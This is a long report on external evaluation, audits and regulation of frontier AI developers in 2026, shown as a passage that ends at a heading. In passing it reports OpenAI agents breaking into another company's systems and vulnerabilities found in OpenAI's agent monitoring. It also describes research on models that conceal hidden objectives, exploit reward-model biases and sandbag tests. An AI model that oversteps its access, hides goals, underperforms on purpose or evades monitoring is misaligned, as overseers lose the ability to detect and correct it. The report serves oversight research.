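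METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before it could publish the post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or their tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

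This arrangement seems to have worked for Sol, although only METR and OpenAI know what the draft contained. It would be harder to sustain if METR found that a model was too dangerous to release. A favorable report is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one, just as a passed test is weaker evidence when the developer chooses which results to publish.

Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some of it, and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR took this as evidence that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing a model before release can't settle whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

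### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR got some of that access a few weeks later. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They could read internal code and documentation and question some of the technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to the broadcaster CNA.

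They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had in its spring exercise on Anthropic's monitoring. Both results suggest that other developers should expect similar faults.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. They had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. As with GPT-5.5, the public has to rely on the developer's statement that it fixed what outsiders found. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

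OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, as they could in some of their earlier evaluations, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI removed. OpenAI may have good reason to keep weaknesses in a monitoring system secret, but that doesn't justify hiding whether it redacted anything.

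METR and Redwood say the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. It went well as a trial of access, since two people with 16 working days found faults that OpenAI considered worth fixing. It was much less useful as assurance for outsiders, who know that the system had faults but not how serious the remaining ones might be.

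### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He was responding to alarm over the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and to a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

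Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
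- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims come close to a safety case, and they depend on one another. Finding no sign of subversion in tests or records of internal use would mean much less if a model could plan it without leaving detectable reasoning. The claim about detection addresses this weakness, which other tests share. Training records provide a different kind of evidence, because they can show whether OpenAI rewarded bad behaviour even if the model now conceals it.

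OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, along with training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

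Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge.

The rule for conversations with staff is more unusual. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but if an employee reveals a problem that left no record, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo's right to report refusals helps here, because a developer that kept refusing would look as if it had something to hide.

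Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

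### Does this keep Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers said it didn't. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage the people with the most worrying information from contacting Apollo.

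OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company sets different terms for each assessor and can often approve who is on the research teams.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made some of the strongest criticisms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three may feel aggrieved, but they also saw the negotiations or the earlier outside work firsthand.

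OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

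The two sides are partly talking about different things. Apollo may well have enough access to assess its four claims, and the agreements allow much more than the few days of testing that evaluators often got before. But an assessor limited to approved topics and people is less likely than an ordinary employee to notice a problem that nobody asked about. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. So even if all four reports are excellent, readers will still know little about the company as a whole.

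If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027, so its full findings are unlikely before then. OpenAI and Transluce also plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027 on more models and on how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic said embedded evaluators should assess how a company operates, look for blind spots and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.

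In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, but Anthropic can't veto their findings. This is closer to employee-level access than anything in OpenAI's announcement (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

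Not every evaluator gets these terms, because Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. It would be better to decide this beforehand, since an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to soften its criticism.

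There are also doubts about the evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business, Faculty, directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day it announced that partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to its clients, so it seems to fail that test. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

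McCandlish says the work behind the November report on Anthropic's speed-up began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The report's heavy redactions show that a developer can give an evaluator unusually deep access and still leave the public with little evidence, but they don't show how the new terms will work. The embedded team's reports will be a better test, because Anthropic has agreed to narrower grounds for redacting them.

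The table compares the terms of these engagements. The last column shows whether outsiders checked what the developer did after a finding.

| Engagement in 2026 | Access | Scope | Control over publication | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GPT-5.5 (April) | Safeguards before release, with malicious requests supplied by OpenAI | Misuse for cyberattacks | Jailbreak and missing check both public in release week | AISI could not verify the final configuration |
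| METR, Frontier Risk Report (February–March) | Internal models and private information at four developers | Rogue AI agents inside the companies | Companies could not veto the industry-wide report | OpenAI updated its answers for the Sol evaluation |
| METR, review of Anthropic's February risk report (May) | The report and some private material | Risk from automated research | METR published reviews of both versions | METR assessed the planned corrections |
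| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Final model, "railfree" version and written reasoning | Mainly capabilities | OpenAI's approval required | No repair to check; METR tested the final version |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI pilot (July–August) | Internal code, documents and some staff | One monitoring system | Summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions | Fixes not verified |
| METR, Anthropic's research speed (August–October) | Training and computing data, unreleased results and interviews | How fast AI progress is accelerating | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | No repair to check |
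| METR, embedded at Anthropic (from October) | Close to that of an internal risk team | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto; METR can challenge narrow redactions | Continuing access would allow it |
| Four assessors at OpenAI (from November) | Selected models, records and approved staff | Separate alignment and monitoring tasks | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the effect | Follow-up planned with Transluce and under discussion with METR |

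## Do laws and standards require the three to be combined?

No law or standard yet requires a developer to combine red-teaming, an external audit and a model card in one safety argument, but two come close. European Union rules require developers of the most powerful models to red-team them and send the regulator a report justifying their release, but the report doesn't have to be independently audited. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether large developers have followed the state's safety and disclosure rules, which don't include red-teaming.

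| Instrument | In effect | Covers | Adversarial testing | Outside assessment | Published documents | Are the three linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Required | Required by the code, with two exemptions | A summary, where necessary | Largely: one report to the regulator covers all the evidence |
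| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; audits for developers with revenue over $500 million | Not mentioned | Annual compliance audit | Safety framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Partly: the auditor checks the disclosures |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | January 2026 and January 2027 | Similar to Illinois | Risk assessment, but no separate duty to red-team | No annual audit | Safety framework and transparency report | No |
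| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Six companies | Monitoring of capabilities and behaviour | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None reported | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023; voluntary | Any organisation | Testing recommended | Recommended, but independent staff will do | Records recommended, not necessarily public | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023; voluntary | Any organisation | Not specified | Optional certification | Internal records | No |

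The last two are general guides to managing AI. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends regular assessment by outsiders or by employees who didn't build the system. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

California also passed two laws on AI assessors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither bill, in that form, would have required developers to hire an assessor.

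### The EU model report

Article 55 requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to write a Model Report before releasing a model. They must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, how much safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the argument. This is close to a safety case, though the code doesn't require the developer to break the argument into claims or list the objections to it.

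The report must also include:

- all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with the methods of testing, scoring and elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows;
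- an account of whether and how the outside evaluators influenced the decision to release.

The random samples let the regulator look for scoring mistakes without relying on examples the developer chose. For example, five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one mistake if the scorer got 30% of responses wrong, but only about a 5% chance if it got 1% wrong. The regulator can ask for more samples.

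The code lists red-teaming among the methods for evaluating a model. Developers must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, and the more their safety argument depends on those safeguards, the more testing they must do. A developer that relied on a filter to block ransomware requests would therefore have to attack the filter as well as the model.

Outside evaluators must also test the model. The code calls for giving them adequate time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum. That is five times what SecureBio received for GPT-6 Astra.

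According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The earlier model can be one the developer released before the code was published in July 2025, even if it never went through the full assessment. The developer must know enough about that model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. But a developer that misjudges the earlier model could still skip the outside test of the new one, which might have revealed the mistake.

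Outside evaluation continues after release. Developers agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless the comparable-safety exemption applies. They can't normally delay or block publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, but they can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. METR didn't have this protection against delayed or blocked publication when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

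The full report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The developer normally has to provide it by the time of release, but can get up to 15 extra business days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Developers publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

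A developer must update the report if something materially undermines the safety argument, such as the model gaining access to new tools, an example the code gives. In the ransomware case, letting the chatbot open files in online storage could require a new assessment before customers get the feature. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

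If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or reduce the risks and assess them again. But the developer writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. It also checks its own compliance with its safety policy each year. External auditors can be part of the developer's internal controls, but the code doesn't require an independent compliance audit.

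The AI Office is therefore the main outside check on the argument as a whole. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can still disagree with a well-documented report.

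### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, has an outside auditor check the company's compliance but doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use third parties to assess risk, among other things. They must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

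From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied with these requirements. The audit covers the transparency report as well as the framework, so this is the most direct legal link between an external audit and a published model card. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

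The law also addresses some of the conflicts of interest found in voluntary assessments. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and it is unclear whether an ordinary consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

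The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor saw. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

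For each redaction, the developer must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. No such rule applied to the public summary of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. Legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some unredacted copies, since the law exempts any they hold from freedom of information requests, but the law gives them no clear right to one. The EU's AI Office has much better access to the developer's evidence.

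A critical audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. But if the developer skips the audit, makes materially misleading statements or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) would cost $1 million or more, so a first fine might be no more than the cost of the skipped audit. Damage to the company's reputation could be a stronger deterrent.

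The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A person who used a chatbot's code to run a ransomware attack would probably fall outside this definition, even if the damage were enormous, so the auditor might never need to look at finding F-031.

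### What the other frameworks ask for

Illinois copied much of its law from California and New York. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit that Illinois requires. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk, but don't require an independent auditor to confirm that the disclosures are true.

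Seth and Sankarapu point out that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to determine whether developers were meeting its safety requirements. SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophic risk but dropped that check. Seth and Sankarapu say SB 1047's civil penalties were dropped too, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that SB 53 does have fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

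Few governance frameworks require or recommend disclosing the conditions under which evaluators worked. In a 2025 paper on audit cards, Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process, such as how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only two did so for evaluators' access and resources: the EU's AI Act with its draft code of practice, and an international scientific report, which has no legal force.

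NIST's framework was one of the eight but not one of the two. Staufer and colleagues classed six entries as regulations, and only the EU's called for either kind of disclosure. Their yes-or-no scoring counts a brief recommendation the same as a detailed legal duty. The survey is also out of date in places because it used the third draft of the EU code and a US executive order that had already been repealed. Illinois passed its law after the survey, and the audit report under that law would cover integrity and at least part of access.

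### Should audits be mandatory?

One argument for a legal requirement is that it would give evaluators more bargaining power. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on seeing its records, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal basis for asking. Signatories of the White House Accord promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR, but the promise is voluntary, so it provides no such basis. OpenAI's November agreements show that companies can act on such a promise and still negotiate different terms with each assessor.

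A law can also set a common minimum, so that a careful company isn't put at a disadvantage by paying for an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions fit, because the three states' disclosure rules are now similar but only one state requires an audit. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

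No mandate yet covers the whole process. Illinois requires audits, due in 2028, but an auditor can complete one without testing a model. NPR reported in September that no law required third-party evaluations, which overlooked the Illinois audits but was right about testing. The EU code calls for outside testing, but companies can choose not to sign it.

One objection is that nobody yet knows what a good audit should contain. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the audit card paper, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

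Premature rules could also be hard to improve. Seth and Sankarapu argue that once a law accepts behavioural tests as proof of safety, later laws will probably copy it, and developers will have less reason to produce stronger evidence. They present this as a reasonable expectation and don't claim to have proved it. They would rather extend the existing voluntary arrangements than impose new mandates soon.

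The other main worry is box-ticking. An auditor can only check compliance with a promise if the promise is specific. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so an auditor would struggle to find them in breach.

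Those scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how safely they behaved, and they depend on the researchers' choice of criteria. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had earlier proposed the risk management model behind the criteria. But vague promises are a problem whatever the exact scores, and a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Illinois requires each framework to cover ten topics, which limits what a company can leave out, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough.

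The immaturity of the science is a much stronger objection to laws that prescribe particular tests than to rules on conflicts of interest, access to records and complete reporting of results, which other industries have used for decades. The EU code requires "state of the art" methods instead of prescribing tests, though whether a company has met such a flexible standard is open to argument. Illinois could reduce the risk of box-ticking by asking auditors to judge whether a company's framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. Legislators will have little evidence about how the audits work until the first reports appear, in 2028 at the earliest.

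## How could a combined framework be validated?

An assessment that combines red-teaming, an external audit and a model card ends in a verdict, such as "safe enough to release". To validate the framework, researchers would have to show that its verdicts match how safe the systems are. They would have to answer four questions, each with its own kind of study.

| Question | Study design | Main difficulty |
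|---|---|---|
| Do different assessors reach the same verdict? | Several teams assess the same systems without conferring | Teams can agree and all be wrong |
| Do assessors find flaws that are known to be there? | Researchers plant flaws in some systems and leave others sound | Planted flaws may not resemble real ones |
| Do the verdicts predict later harm? | Assessors record verdicts before release, and a panel counts incidents afterwards | Serious incidents and frontier releases are both rare |
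| Does using the framework make systems safer? | Researchers decide at random who uses it, then compare the results | There are few developers to compare |

Most AI experiments so far concern planted flaws. Some of the best evidence that better auditing can change behaviour comes from factories in India.

### Do different assessors agree?

High agreement between assessors is weak evidence of reliability when they approve nearly every system. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams assess the same 40 systems with the same access, budget and criteria. Each team approves 36 systems, and they give the same verdict on 34, or 85%. Two teams that each approved 90% of systems at random would be expected to agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the seven systems that at least one team rejected, both teams rejected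 only one.

The study would be more useful in two stages. In the first, every team gets the same evidence, such as attack logs, interview notes and a draft card, so any disagreement comes from their judgement. In the second, the teams gather their own evidence on new systems. If they disagree much more in the second stage, the framework's designers should standardise the tests before they debate thresholds.

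Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests how much assessments can vary. Anthropic ran an AI agent many times, from the same starting point and with the same tools, to investigate a model with a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in 13% of the runs. Human experts may be more consistent, but they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Low agreement between teams would show that a verdict depends heavily on who gives it. Even teams that agreed could be wrong, because they might all trust the same faulty test.

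### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In a planted-flaw trial, researchers deliberately build a fault into a system and give the system to assessors without telling them what the fault is. The trial extends the idea of a positive control from one red-team procedure to a whole assessment.

The best-known trial of this kind is the hidden-objective experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite in favour of examining models' internals. Anthropic ran it in 2025 as an "auditing game" with four teams. Anthropic's model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Because of these biases, reward models sometimes give high scores for features that don't improve an answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a copy from a public model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing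 Game Model Organism*. The copy would, for example, recommend films or add a country's population in brackets when nobody had asked.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without internal tools or training data. The result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but it concerns one flaw in one model. Even if all four teams had worked under identical conditions, three successes in four would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 19% to 99%.

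The public copy also shows that results depend heavily on how researchers plant a flaw. In the original game, one prompting technique revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but it almost never worked on the copy.

AI agents make it possible to repeat such trials many times. When Anthropic ran many copies of its agent in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate on the 2025 game rose from 13% to 42%. Anthropic had used that game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on other flaws. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it collected.

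AuditBench is a larger test set of 56 models. Its designers planted four versions of each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used a second AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58%. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51% on the easiest versions to 22% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which versions are most like a future frontier model, so an auditor who quoted only the 51% could badly overstate what the tools can do.

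AuditBench also gives mixed evidence on the value of deeper access. Anthropic found that tools for examining a model's internals, together with a search of its training data, were key to winning the 2025 game. In AuditBench, such tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One reason is that the investigator often failed to use the clues they produced. In one case, a tool picked up internal activity related to programming contests, a strong clue to the planted behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A trial therefore has to measure whether assessors reach the right conclusion with a tool, not just whether the tool produces good clues.

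Planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside it that a natural flaw might not. But researchers who train a model to hide something may produce a better-hidden flaw than would arise by accident.

### False alarms on sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses aren't penalised, so the test set can't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound model. Like a red team's success rate, a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

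In the main game of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on some tests than they could have, and three were sound. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to work out which were which. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three sound ones.

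The second team then got deeper access and up to 80 more person-hours. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but its score rose only to two out of five, the same score a team would have got by calling every model a sandbagger without testing any.

The game was deliberately hard, since the team that prepared the models could give the sound ones odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. Taylor and colleagues also say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one investigating team are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the result is a good reason to demand false-alarm figures, especially since a false alarm could delay a useful product for months.

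Detection rates also depend on how much access the auditors have. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the methods that showed promise need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. A good result from a team with full access would therefore be weak evidence of how well an audit at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, would perform.

### A trial of the full combination

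A trial of all three practices needs flaws in more than the models. Researchers could create mock developers, each with a model, a test log, computing records, staff to interview and a draft system card. They could then plant faults such as these:

- The chatbot gives serious help with ransomware when the request is in a spreadsheet.
- The test log omits a failed red-team campaign that appears in the computing records.
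- The card reports results for a configuration that customers don't use.
- Staff closed a finding without repeating the attack after the repair.

Suppose the assessors find 18 of 20 such flaws. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If they also approve 80% of sound systems, an approval at the observed rate has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 (0.1 divided by 0.8), so it would cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of eight. At the bottom of the interval, it would cut them by a factor of only about 2.5.

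Finding 90 of 100 flaws would narrow the interval to about 82% to 95%. The trial also needs many systems without flaws, because a team that raises no false alarms on 20 of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Researchers could measure what the combination adds by comparing it with red-teaming alone. Suppose separate teams examine the same 20 flawed systems. Red-teaming alone finds flaws in 12 of them, and the combination finds flaws in those 12 and six more. If the two approaches were equally good, all six differences would favor the same approach only about 3% of the time. If the teams had examined different sets of 20 systems, the same totals would be weaker evidence, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

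Both teams must have the same total budget, or the combination may win just because it had more time and money. The mix of planted flaws can also bias the result. A red team without access to records can't find a missing log entry, so researchers could guarantee a win for the combination by planting mostly flaws in the records. They should report results for each type of flaw, and base the mix on flaws that evaluators have found at real companies.

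### Errors in the audit itself

A validation study can also go wrong because of a bug in its code. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of error they found in their own work. They altered the questions in safety benchmarks and measured how the scores changed, to check whether the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Rewording a question should not change the score, while changing what it asks about should change the answer on some benchmarks but not on others.

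| Kind of error | What happened |
|---|---|
| The change has no effect | The code relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the new labels |
| The program misreads answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong |
| The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant the model almost always chose the stereotype |
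| The statistics break up matched pairs | The analysis resampled the original and altered questions separately, which made the margins of error unreliable |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | A score that didn't change could mean a broken benchmark or a perfectly fair model |

All of these errors can produce plausible numbers, so a reader of the final report could not detect them. Li and colleagues introduced one of the bugs while fixing another, and caught it only because they inspected the detailed output after rerunning the tests.

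The study is small, covering two fairly small models and 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six of the paper's quality checks, because two of the checks weren't fully in place. The study is good evidence that these errors happen, but it can't show how common they are. It also examined one narrow type of audit, which involves no interviews or company records.

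Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every bug, including how it affected the reported result and how much the fix changed that result. A planted-flaw trial should publish one too. Its organisers could also include a few flaws that any competent team would find. If every team appeared to miss them, the scoring would probably be at fault.

### Do the verdicts predict harm?

Researchers would need to follow real releases to learn whether the framework covers the right dangers, because planted flaws can't show this. Assessors would record a verdict before each release, and a year later a panel that didn't know the verdicts would decide whether a serious incident had occurred.

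Suppose 15% of ordinary releases lead to a serious incident, compared with 5% of releases approved under the framework. The usual formula for the number of releases needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.10. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 140 releases per group, or 280 in total. If the whole industry made 40 frontier releases a year, which is an illustrative figure, the study would take seven years. Both the models and the framework would have changed a great deal by then.

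Even data on 280 releases might not show whether the framework works, because careful developers may be more likely to seek approval and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. Popular models also have more users who could cause or report an incident. And if a developer repairs a system after it is rejected, the repair may prevent an incident, which would make the rejection look like a false alarm in the data.

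Researchers could instead count a more common event, such as an outside team finding a universal jailbreak within 90 days. Detecting a drop in that rate from 60% to 30% would take only about 42 releases per group. They would still have to show that such jailbreaks are connected to serious harm.

Another option is to ask assessors for probabilities. Srivastava and Sah say that stated confidence should match observed frequencies wherever anyone can check. If assessors give 50 claims a 90% chance of holding up, about 45 should do so. If only 40 did, the assessors would probably be overconfident. If the claims were independent and the 90% figure were right, 40 or fewer would hold up only about 2% of the time. One safety assessment can contain many claims, so this check doesn't need hundreds of releases.

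Outcomes alone can't show whether a release decision was justified, since a developer could release a system after almost no testing and have no incidents for a year. Researchers therefore also need to judge the evidence available when the decision was made.

### The Hugging Face incident

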